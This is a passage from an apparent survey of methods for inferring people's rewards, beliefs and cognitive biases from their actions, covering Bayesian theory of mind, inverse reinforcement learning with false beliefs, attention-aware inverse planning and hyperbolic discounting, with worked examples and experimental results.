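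An observer has to infer the student's beliefs and desires together, because the same walk could reflect a mild preference for Mexican food and a belief that the truck is probably there, or a strong preference and a belief that it probably isn't. Suppose the detour takes 2 units of effort whether or not the truck is there, and the student won't eat Lebanese food. The detour is worth making only if the probability of finding the Mexican truck, times the extra value of Mexican over Korean food, exceeds 2. If Mexican food is worth 4 more, the student must think the truck is more than 50 per cent likely to be there. If it is worth 10 more, any probability above 20 per cent is enough.

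The model is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent keeps probabilities for whatever it cannot see. For a single action, Bayes' rule becomes

Bayes' rule can model how an observer infers a person's beliefs, desires, percepts and situation from an action: P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × prior. The terms on the right represent how likely the action is given the person's new beliefs and desires, how likely those beliefs are given the person's percepts and old beliefs, how likely the percepts are given the situation, and the prior.

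From right to left, the terms after the prior describe what the student can see from a given spot, how that changes the student's beliefs, and what the student then does under the noisy choice rule.

The team compared this model with three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes that the student knows where every truck is, NoCost assumes that walking takes no effort, and MotionHeuristic links movements directly to ratings without any model of a mind. In one experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In another, 176 people could not see the food carts at all and had to infer their positions from the path of someone whose preferences they knew. If that person looks north, goes on to the west and then returns north, the second-favourite cart is probably in the north, and the favourite is in the west but closed. The correlations with people's judgments were:

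| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model also makes its estimates of desires worse, which matters even to someone who wants only the reward function. The experiment with hidden carts is the most persuasive, because the team had not designed the model for that task. The results on desires are less fine-grained than they look, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types and the model's predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings within a type. MotionHeuristic also predicted beliefs about as well as the full model, though it needed five fitted weights.

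The researchers generated 78 scenarios but left five out of the analysis because no rational agent would behave as the agents in them did. Excluding these scenarios is reasonable in a test of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but it means the results don't cover how people interpret irrational behaviour, which causes the most trouble for reward inference.

Later work has moved beyond dots on a grid. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) models an agent with a body, noisy movements and a sense of how objects fall. In the model, the agent is exponentially more likely to choose plans that take less energy. In one experiment, 60 people judged the goals and actions of someone building with blocks, where picking up one block could let the others drop into place. The model matched their judgments better than a standard robot planner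 without the physics, simple rules of thumb, or a version of ChatGPT that can interpret images.

### How much of theory of mind is IRL?

The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger made the comparison explicit in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019). The paper proposes that we predict what people will do by simulating a reinforcement learner with their beliefs and desires, and that we infer those beliefs and desires from their actions by inverting the simulation. Researchers disagree on the details of the comparison. Some treat the reward function as a person's goal, others as their desires or as an intention for one particular occasion.

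Jara-Ettinger also lists ways IRL falls short of what people do. The models represent a belief as a probability for every possible state of the world, but when Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits out old wine, we infer that she didn't know about the wine without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. Jara-Ettinger suggests that we start by assuming that others believe what we believe and then look for the differences that matter. Desires also have a structure that a number for each state does not capture well. Someone may like coffee with sugar but neither alone, or want coffee only after eating.

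The most important gap for reward inference is in the human model, because IRL usually assumes that everyone turns beliefs and desires into actions in the same way. In daily life we learn how particular people think, and we know that they forget things, get impatient and miss solutions that seem obvious afterwards. Ho and Griffiths cite experiments in which people inferred someone's preferences from both their choice and how long they took to make it, and others in which people reasoned about inconsistent planning. Our everyday theory of mind may therefore be richer than psychologists' formal models of it.

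### What the observer concludes and what the actor wants

Psychologists use P(actions | goal) to describe what an observer expects someone with that goal to do, while IRL researchers need it to describe what people with that goal really do. Psychologists can test their theory by asking observers what they conclude, and the theory succeeds if it predicts those conclusions, even wrong ones. To test whether an inferred reward is right, IRL researchers need to know what the actor wanted. The maze and food-truck experiments could not test this, because the researchers had made up the aliens and the student.

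A machine that infers goals as people do, by inverse planning, can be expected to find a person's true reward function only where people's expectations of one another are accurate. Ho and Griffiths recommend human theory of mind as a model for engineers, but they also report that people treat others as maximisers of expected utility, and that this is false as a theory of how people decide. A machine that copied human observers perfectly would make the same mistake.

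According to Baker and colleagues, people may well plan a walk to food efficiently and expect others to do the same, because it is an ancient problem in which the main concern is effort. In that case an observer's conclusions will usually be correct. But people may also assume efficient planning in settings where others do not plan well, and Baker and colleagues suspect that this is why experiments on irrational choice surprise us so much. For example, a shopper may prefer the cereal on the bottom shelf but usually pick the one at eye level. Most people watching her would say that she likes the eye-level cereal, and a machine scored on its agreement with them would get full marks for the same wrong answer. Asking more observers would not help, because they would tend to make the same error.

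Observers can also infer someone's goals correctly only because they share them. *Mind or Message?* (2026) tested this with AI agents that had to infer a partner's priorities from a transcript. The researchers knew the partner's actual priorities and changed only the agent's own. Agents named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6 per cent of the time when their own priorities matched the partner's, and 51.6 per cent when the two were opposed. Because the transcript was the same, the difference came from agents projecting their own preferences onto the partner. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but if human observers start from their own beliefs, as Jara-Ettinger suggests, their judgments also need to be checked for projection.

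There are still good reasons to use human judgment as a yardstick. Outside the laboratory, nobody can look up a person's true reward function, and other people at least know a lot about what humans tend to want. If every observer sees that a woman changed her mind but an algorithm classifies her path as random, the algorithm has probably left something out. Owain Evans and colleagues later used the same yardstick for characters with biases and false beliefs. Jara-Ettinger even proposes that theory of mind may work well because it only approximates how people choose.

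How people infer goals matters most for modelling an actor who is trying to communicate. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which people crossed a coloured grid to a goal worth 10 points. Some colours were safe, and people lost 2 points for each square of the others they stepped on. One group simply did the task, and another also tried to show an observer which colours were safe. Someone who is showing might take a detour across a safe colour, which would be pointless for someone who only wants to reach the goal. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the people who were showing. People in such cases choose their actions by predicting what an observer will conclude, so an accurate model of the actor has to include a model of the observer.

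The same applies to praise and criticism. Ho and Griffiths report that people gave a beginner a high reward for a moderately good move but gave an expert a low or negative reward for the same move. An algorithm that treated these rewards as the value of the move would get two contradictory answers, whereas a human learner would understand both.

An experiment with known rewards can also include human observers, who see the same behaviour as the machine and are not told the rewards. The machine could then be more accurate than the people, which is impossible when their judgment is treated as the truth.

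## False beliefs and limited attention

A driver can get home by the main road or by a side street that is ten minutes quicker. The side street is icy, and anyone who takes it has a one in ten chance of hitting a parked car. She takes the side street and hits one.

An observer who assumes that she knew all this and planned perfectly can work out how much she minds a crash. Let C be the number of minutes of delay that would bother her as much as a crash. The side street is the better choice only if 0.1 × C is less than 10, so the observer would conclude that a crash bothers her less than a 100-minute delay. Few drivers feel that way, and at least three other explanations are more likely.

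- She has her facts wrong. She heard that the council had gritted the street, and thinks there is only a one in ten chance that it is still icy.
- She misunderstands how her actions work. She knows about the ice but thinks that braking hard will nearly always stop the car.
- She did not notice the ice. She knows what ice does, and it was in plain view, but she was watching a cyclist.

Each explanation changes the risk that went into her plan, and therefore what her choice shows about C:

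| Explanation | Risk of a crash in her plan | What the choice shows about C |
|---|---|---|
| She knew everything | 10% | Less than 100 minutes |
| She thought the street was probably gritted | 1% | Less than 1,000 minutes |
| She overrated her brakes | 2% | Less than 500 minutes |
| She did not notice the ice | 0% | Nothing |

The noisy choice rule would blur these limits, but the differences between the rows would remain.

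The explanations also lead to different predictions. If she overrates her brakes, she will make the same mistake on every icy street. Once the car starts to slide, she may brake or steer in ways that worsen the slide, and an observer who assumes she understands the car could conclude that she meant to hit the parked car. If she wrongly believed the street had been gritted, a road sign would change her mind. If the cyclist distracted her, she will probably see the ice when there is no cyclist.

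Researchers can't separate what a person believes from what she wants by watching a single trip, such as the student's walk past the Korean food truck. They have to know one of the two in advance, restrict what both can be, or find evidence that depends on only one.

### Learning what a person thinks the controls do

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) began with tasks whose rewards they knew so that they could learn a person's internal model, the person's own idea of how actions change the world. Psychologists had long known that these models can be wrong. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, and the paper cites a 1981 study by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green in which people's judgments about moving objects were closer to an Aristotelian theory of motion than to Newton's.

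A recording of the driver's skid does not reveal her internal model directly, because it shows what the brakes did and not what she expected them to do. The method has to work back from her actions. It assumes that people follow the noisy choice rule, with values from the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here V is the soft value of a state, and T is the person's internal model. T gives the probability the person assigns to ending up in state s′, which may differ from the real probability. Since R is known, the algorithm can look for the T that makes the recorded actions most probable. It adjusts T and the values Q together, and penalises any gap between the two sides of the equation so that the values follow from the internal model. Each task has its own Q, but all tasks share the same T, because a person's idea of the controls does not depend on where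 they are going.

Watching someone steer to a single target is not enough to infer their internal model, because a model in which every button leads straight to that target would explain everything they did. Adding more targets rules this model out, since the same button can't lead straight to all of them. The researchers also tried a restriction under which the modeled person may mix up the buttons but can only expect outcomes that some button could really produce.

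One of the fitted model's two uses is to infer rewards on new tasks, with an IRL algorithm using the person's T in place of the real one. In a simulated grid world, standard maximum entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards of misguided users, whose actions made sense only under their own internal model. It succeeded when it used the internal model fitted on earlier tasks. A variant that estimated the rewards and internal model together did better than chance but much worse than fitting the internal model first. Reddy and colleagues' algorithm can in principle learn from tasks with unknown rewards, but they found that this usually made the internal model too hard to learn.

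The other use is assistance. When the user presses a button, the machine works out where the user expects it to lead and takes the action that will really lead there:

action = the a that minimises D( T(s′ | s, button) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) ),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The machine does not need to know the user's final goal. It only needs to know what the user expects to happen next.

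Twelve people tested the assistance on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places. In the unassisted game, people played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often hit the ground. The algorithm fitted an internal model in which the game ran more slowly. With assistance based on this model, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were statistically significant. They also went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which helped them keep the craft steady. Their average ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), included:

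| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |

This is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that the players held the fitted beliefs. Nobody knows a person's true internal model, so the team could not check the estimate directly. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might help anyone. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people may know the real rules but lack the mental resources to plan with them. The difference hardly matters for landing the craft, but it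 matters more for predicting what the player would do with unlimited time to think, because a false belief would still be a handicap and slow reactions would not.

The study did not test reward inference on people either, only on simulated users whose internal models the researchers had chosen. The method also assumes that a user's internal model stays fixed. That assumption suits someone who has practised with the controls and still finds them awkward, but not a beginner who is learning from crashes.

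Other fields had already used the same idea. Reddy and colleagues credit Anna Rafferty and colleagues with inferring students' misconceptions from their actions in educational games, to give each student suitable hints. Golub and colleagues had fitted internal models to people's control of brain-machine interfaces, which translate brain signals into movements of a device. In both settings, the researchers knew the person's goal and wanted to find out what that person misunderstood.

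### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Outside a game or a classroom, the observer often doesn't know the goal. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an expert's rewards and internal model at the same time. To limit the confusion between a high reward and a falsely optimistic belief, they give each internal model T a prior probability proportional to

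exp( λ Σ log T(s′ | s, a) ),

where the sum runs over the transitions in the recordings. An internal model that predicts what really happened gets a higher prior, and λ sets how strongly. If the observer of the icy street had recordings of many such trips, a large λ would mean assuming that the driver knew the risk was close to 10 per cent. A λ of zero would allow her to believe anything.

Wei and colleagues say that the prior solves the problem only "to some extent". They mainly wanted to train machines that perform well with limited data, and they compared algorithms by how well the resulting policies performed in simulated environments. This comparison does not show whether the estimated rewards matched the expert's.

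Neuroscientists estimate both for a different reason. They want to know what an animal believes at each moment so that they can look for that belief in its brain. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, treat the animal as rational given its understanding of the task, which may be mistaken. In their task, an animal moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random. It can't see the food, but each box displays a colour that hints at whether there is any inside. Walking to a box and pressing the button that opens it both reduce the animal's reward.

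As in the Bayesian theory of mind, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process. The animal keeps a belief b, the probability that a box contains food. When it opens the box, it takes any food there, so b falls to zero. After that, leaving the colour aside, b changes at each step to

b × (1 − q) + (1 − b) × p,

where p is the chance that food appears in an empty box and q the chance that it disappears from a full one. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, the real values for one box were 0.15 and 0.05, but the animal thought they were 0.2 and 0.1. Two steps after emptying the box, it would therefore put the chance of food at 34 per cent, when the true figure was 27.

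An animal that expects food to return quickly will come back early, and so will an animal that finds the button easy to press. The observer can separate the two because the belief changes with the colours and the time since the last visit, while the effort of pressing stays the same. The algorithm starts with a guess about the animal's assumptions and the effort its actions take. It then alternates between estimating what the animal probably believed at each moment and adjusting the guess to make the recorded actions more probable given those beliefs.

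Wu and colleagues tested this method on 5,000 time steps of simulated behaviour. The estimates came close to the true values, but the remaining errors followed a pattern. The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original simulated animal did, and a higher penalty for pressing the button kept it from opening the boxes too often. An animal simulated with the fitted values behaved much like the original, so the behaviour determined the combination of beliefs and penalty better than it determined either one. The team expects the errors to shrink with more data, which is plausible here because the simulated animal followed the model.

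In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) extended the method to continuous movement. They tested it on a task in which an animal steers through a virtual world to a "firefly" that is visible only briefly, so the animal must remember the target's location and track its own motion. Solving the task separately for every possible set of assumptions would take too long, so they trained a neural network to give a near-optimal policy for any set in a chosen range. They then searched that range for the set that best explained the recorded path. For simulated animals, the true values nearly always lay within the estimated margins of error.

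Behaviour alone does not determine both an animal's rewards and its internal model, so Daptardar and colleagues assume that the animal understands the task's structure and can be wrong only about a few numbers. This is reasonable for an animal trained on a task that the experimenter designed, but much less so for a driver on an icy street, who might be wrong about almost anything. They also warn that the method will return a best fit even if the animal's real misconception is not among the options.

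Brain recordings could provide evidence about beliefs that does not come from actions. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) first infers beliefs from behaviour, a step called *inverse rational control*, and then looks for them in neural activity. In a talk about this work, Pitkow reports a test on an artificial neural network trained to forage. The team inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour and then found how its internal activity represented them.

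### Judging behaviour that has not finished

People can also show what they want by comparing two short clips of a robot's behaviour. A clip shows the outcome of each action, so the viewer doesn't need to understand the controls to judge what is on screen. But the clip usually stops before the robot has finished, so the viewer has to imagine the rest.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where each step has a reward of −1. A viewer who wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly compares two clips. In clip A, the robot takes one step to the left edge of the grid. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the treasure. Most people would prefer B. A viewer who wrongly thinks that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would prefer A, because going left would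 then be the shorter route.

To learn from such choices, a machine needs a rule for how people score a clip. Marklund and Van Roy compare three, each of which goes into the noisy choice rule:

| Score | Formula | What the viewer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s, a) | Only the rewards in the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] | How far each step falls short of the best one |
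| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s, a) + V(last state) | The rewards in the clip plus what the viewer expects afterwards |

Under partial return, clip A scores −1 and clip B scores −2, so a viewer who wants the treasure should prefer A whatever they believe. Christiano and colleagues popularised the partial return rule in 2017. The reward functions they learned gave credit for rewards that had not yet arrived, which suggested that the rule was incomplete and that viewers were looking ahead.

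Knox and colleagues proposed the cumulative advantage in 2024 to account for this. It works if the viewer understands the environment. If the viewer prefers clip A because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, a machine that assumes they know the true layout will explain the move left by wrongly inferring a large reward at the left edge.

In the bootstrapped return, V is the viewer's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward that will follow the clip. The machine learns r and V together, so the viewer's mistaken hope about the left edge goes into V, and r still shows that the viewer wants only the treasure. The two can be separated because r is summed over the whole clip, while V depends only on where the clip ends. If two clips both end at the turn into the icy side street, the viewer's belief about whether the street is safe or deadly affects both scores equally, so a choice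 between them shows only what the viewer thinks of the route there.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works under two assumptions. The first is that the viewer's long-run preferences fit some reward function. The second is that the viewer prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that the starting point eventually stops mattering in that imagined future. Under these assumptions, if r and some V together reproduce all the viewer's choices between clips, then r ranks whole futures as the viewer does, even if the viewer's beliefs about the environment are wrong.

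They illustrated this with two simulated viewers who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The two made different choices, but the machine recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was slower when the viewers' expectations about the future had more influence on their choices. Showing only pairs of clips that ended on the same square removed most of this difficulty.

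The bootstrapped model is a fairly safe choice if researchers don't know how people judge clips. If people consider only what they see, the machine can set V to zero everywhere and still recover their rewards, whereas a partial-return model infers the wrong rewards if people do look ahead. But if people judge by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three models recovers their rewards. Marklund and Van Roy programmed the simulated viewers to follow the bootstrapped rule, so the experiment doesn't show how real viewers choose. Some real viewers may hardly be paying attention, which is also a problem with human raters of language models.

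### Planning with a simplified scene

A driver can know that the street is icy, and know what ice does, and still plan as if it were dry because the ice doesn't enter her thinking. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed a theory of what people leave out. They suggest that people first simplify a situation and then plan within the simplified version, which they call a construal. A good construal leads to good actions and contains few details. The value of a construal c is

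VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan for the simplified scene, and |c| is the number of things that simplified scene includes. U measures how well the plan works in the real, complete scene, so a skid on the ice lowers U even if the plan left the ice out. Ho and colleagues call the theory value-guided construal. It is a form of resource rationality, the view that people choose well given the effort and limits of their own thinking.

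Suppose a driver wants to overtake a car on a motorway. Another car is in the passing lane, and a third is parked at the roadside. If overtaking safely is worth 10 and each car in the construal subtracts 1, a construal with the two moving cars is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Adding the parked car lowers the value to 7 without improving the plan. Leaving out the car in the passing lane avoids subtracting 1 but risks a collision. The theory therefore predicts that the driver will attend to the two moving cars and ignore the parked one.

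Ho's team tested the theory with mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. All the obstacles were in full view, so any difference in awareness had to come from the person. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include.

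Because people might simply notice whatever is close to their path, the team designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. Afterwards, participants saw two obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted their accuracy and confidence. Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned a route. One had looked at the same patterns while doing another task, and the other had followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The theory still explained part of the planners' memory after the team controlled for both groups' answers.

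In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and the theory predicted which ones they uncovered and how long they looked at them. The team compared the theory, value-guided construal, with ten other explanations, including several kinds of step-by-step search and distance from the route. On each of the nine measures, value-guided construal was one of the two best single predictors.

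These experiments support the theory's predictions about what people attend to, but they don't show how people find a good construal. Ho's team found one by having a computer plan separately with every possible subset of obstacles, which takes far more work than planning once with all of them. A person who did this would save no effort, so people must use some shortcut, which may introduce its own errors. Later research, including *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, has examined how visual attention affects which details people include.

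### Working back from actions to attention

Mark Ho also contributed to the inversion of this theory. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer from a driver's actions what the driver tends to notice or ignore. They add habits to the theory. A driver from North Dakota may look out for ice even when it doesn't matter, while one from southern California may overlook it when it does. A driver in scene s picks a construal C with probability

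π_λ(C | s) ∝ exp( VOR(s, C) + H_λ(s, C) ), with H_λ(s, C) = Σ λ_i φ_i(s, C).

Each φ counts the objects of one kind in the construal, such as ice patches, and λ is the driver's bias towards noticing that kind. A negative λ is a bias to ignore it. The driver chooses a construal at the start and follows the best plan for it throughout the trip. The observer does not know which construal the driver chose, so the probability of a recorded trip ζ is a sum over all of them:

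P(ζ | λ) = Σ_C π_λ(C | s₁) × Π_t π_C(a_t | s_t).

The product is the probability of the driver's actions if she had construal C in mind. Attention-aware inverse planning looks for the λ that makes the recorded trips most probable.

The team's first test was a small grid called DrivingWorld. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. On an ice patch, the car slips to one side with probability 0.4. A driver who notices everything steers around both ice patches in the example. With a bias of −10 against noticing ice, the driver crosses the first patch but avoids the second. With a bias of −100, she crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

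The size of the bias affects whether the driver notices a patch of ice. In the equations, including one more patch subtracts 1 point for the extra detail, and a bias of −10 subtracts another 10, so she will usually notice the patch only if doing so saves her more than 11 points. If slipping could only send her into a cone, ignoring the ice loses at most 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, and she overlooks it. If slipping would send her into a parked car, she could lose the 100 points for the goal as well as 100 for the crash, an average loss of about 0.4 × 200 = 80 points. This is enough to outweigh a bias of −10 but not one of −100.

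To see whether the method could recover such biases, the team simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips across 25 scenes. The estimates for ice and cones were close to the true values, but those for parked cars, the most dangerous objects, were much less accurate.

The same arithmetic explains why a driver's trips contain little information about her bias. She would lose about 200 points by overlooking a parked car straight ahead, so she attends to it whether her bias is −50 or 50. If the car is not in her way, noticing it does not change how she drives. Lacking an estimate of the bias does little harm when predicting trips like these, but it could matter where the penalty for a collision is smaller, because a habit of ignoring parked cars would then start to affect her driving.

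The team also tested whether standard IRL could explain inattention by adjusting the reward. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with a bias of −10 against noticing ice and a bias of 10 towards noticing cones. They gave the IRL algorithm the true reward function and let it add one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount factor, which sets how much the driver cares about the future, and the amount of noise in the driver's choices. None of these adjustments explained the driver's behaviour well. The original driver crossed two patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

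The comparison shows that changing the reward cannot always account for behavior caused by a lapse of attention, at least with rewards of this form. Banerjee and colleagues chose the scene to demonstrate this failure, so it is not evidence of how often the failure occurs. A more flexible reward function, with a separate number for every square, might have matched the trips more closely, but only by attributing to the driver an odd preference for particular patches of ice.

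For a more realistic test, the team took ten scenes from traffic recordings published by the self-driving car company Waymo. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths. The driver under study was a computer program trained by reinforcement learning, and the team limited its attention by showing it only one other vehicle at a time. On a motorway, the program drove almost normally when it saw only the slower car ahead, but crashed into that car when it saw only a car behind. Its biases concerned where other vehicles were, which way they were heading and whether they were on a collision course. The team simulated 215 such drivers and reliably recovered their biases from 80 short trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

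The team estimated biases only for simulated drivers, even in the Waymo scenes. These drivers' attention followed the same equations that the algorithm used to infer it. Real drivers shift their attention during a trip, for example when a child steps into the road, but the simulated drivers kept a single construal throughout.

Banerjee and colleagues also assumed that they knew the reward function, and they leave estimating reward and attention together to future work. When both are unknown, a driver who crosses the ice may have missed it or may be in a hurry. A camera that records where she looks might help, since researchers already use gaze and reaction times to model drivers' attention. If she never looked near the ice, the observer has reason to think she missed it, regardless of how much she minds a crash.

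## Temptation, risk and other systematic biases

People sometimes act against their own plans even when they know all the facts and are paying attention to them. A smoker can light a cigarette while thinking about the risks and wishing she had quit. Psychologists and economists have modeled such systematic biases, and the best-developed models describe how people weigh the future and risk.

### Hyperbolic discounting

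The walker in the first section discounted rewards exponentially, so each step of delay multiplied a reward by the same factor γ. Someone who discounts like this never changes their mind just because time passes. If γ is 0.95 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth 0.95 × 110 = $104.50 today, so they prefer it to $100 today. For the same reason, they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses most of its value at the start of the wait. In the simplest version, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value:

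| When the $100 would arrive | Value of the $100 | Value of $110 one day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 55 |
| In 9 days | 10 | 10 |
| In 30 days | 3.23 | 3.44 |

A month ahead, the person plans to wait for the $110, but when the day comes, they take the $100. Halving the value of money overnight is extreme, so researchers usually write the discount as 1/(1 + kd), where the constant k sets how steep it is. The reversal also happens with less steep curves, in this example for any k above 0.1.

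In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite experiments since the early 1980s in which people reverse their preferences in this way. They also note that only exponential discounting never produces a reversal, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

Their example is a gym membership. Buying it has a value of −1, exercising one step later has a value of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a value of 30. From home, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. At the gym door, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 from going home.

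A *naive* agent does not foresee this reversal, so they buy the membership and then go home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* agent foresees it and never buys. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* agent, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. An observer who ignores discounting will wrongly infer that the naive agent values the membership itself and that the sophisticated agent has no use for a gym.

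The problem remains even if we know exactly how someone discounts. Suppose a second naive person discounts the same way but gets 1 from owning a membership card, loses 1 by exercising and gains nothing afterwards. For both people, buying is worth 1 at home and exercising is worth −1 at the door, so the noisy choice rule predicts identical behaviour. But if we add up their rewards without discounting, the original person should exercise and the card lover should not. Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment. Even unlimited observation of a hyperbolic discounter generally doesn't determine the reward function well enough to work out what that person would do if they discounted exponentially. In the gym example, we can settle the matter using common sense about membership cards, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

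### Two walks past a donut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, brought this psychology into reward inference. Their agent follows the noisy choice rule, with one addition. It keeps track of the delay d, the number of steps between the moment of planning and the action it is thinking about:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β · EU(s, a, d)), with

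EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ].

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent predicts it with the delay set to d + 1, as if its future self would still measure delays from today. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to 0, because by then the choice will be immediate. Both set d to 0 when they act, so only the sophisticated agent predicts its own behaviour correctly. To allow for false beliefs as well, Evans and colleagues give the agent probabilities for whatever it cannot see, as in the food-truck model.

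Their examples take place on a grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a donut store, and ends up eating donuts. This makes little sense for a consistent planner, whatever her tastes, because she should have kept walking if she wanted the cafe and gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started, if she wanted donuts.

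Naive discounting explains why Alice sets out for the cafe but stops for donuts on the way. In the model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, and Alice divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until she receives it. Suppose the donut store's rewards are 10 and then −6, and the cafe's are 6 and then 6. Five steps before the donut store, with the cafe two steps beyond it, donuts are worth 10/6 − 6/7 = 0.81 to Alice and the cafe is worth 6/8 + 6/9 = 1.42, so she prefers the cafe. At the door of the donut store, donuts are worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the cafe is worth 6/3 + 6/4 = 3.5, so she prefers donuts.

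Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid passing the store. Without that route, she would go straight to the nearer donut store, unless she liked the cafe enough to walk past the donuts, correctly believing that she could resist them.

### Inferring tastes, beliefs and biases together

Because an observer sees only the agent's walks, Evans and colleagues infer together its rewards, its beliefs about which places are open, how steeply it discounts, how noisy its choices are, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. They give each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range. A computer then scores each combination in a grid by how probable it makes the observed steps.

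The two main explanations for Alice's walk are that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to donuts, or she would not have set off for it, but not by enough to resist them. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

In the most striking case, the same agent eats donuts in two of three episodes and makes Beth's detour to the cafe in the other. If the model leaves out time inconsistency, the inference is that the agent prefers donuts and the detour was noise. The full model favours a preference for the cafe, since someone who goes out of their way to avoid donuts is probably tempted by them. But the probability it gives is only 0.59 ± 0.05, and this rises if the prior gives less weight to very noisy behaviour.

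The slides for the paper give an example of procrastination in which you can promise a friend comments on a draft. Writing them has a utility of −1, and each day that the friend has them is worth R to you, for up to six days. A consistent planner writes the comments if R is more than about 1/6 and otherwise promises nothing. A naive discounter with R = 0.5 and a discount of 1/(1 + d), where d is the delay in days, makes the promise, because the work is a day away and the plan is worth −1/2 + 0.5 × (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/8) = 0.11. The next day, starting at once is worth −0.20 and starting tomorrow is worth 0.05, so the discounter waits, and never does the work. Evans and colleagues found that, given a week of such delay, a model that assumes consistent planning infers a lower value for helping the friend than a model that allows for discounting does.

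### Asking people to explain the walks

To check these conclusions, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. They argued that people are good at inferring others' preferences in simple, familiar settings. In a pilot, people wrote their own explanations, and four of the most common became the options in Experiment 1.

In that experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and they had watched two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They scored each explanation from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk. The experiment shows that people accept temptation as an explanation, but it provides little evidence about how they infer preferences, because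 the earlier trips had largely revealed which restaurant the walker preferred.

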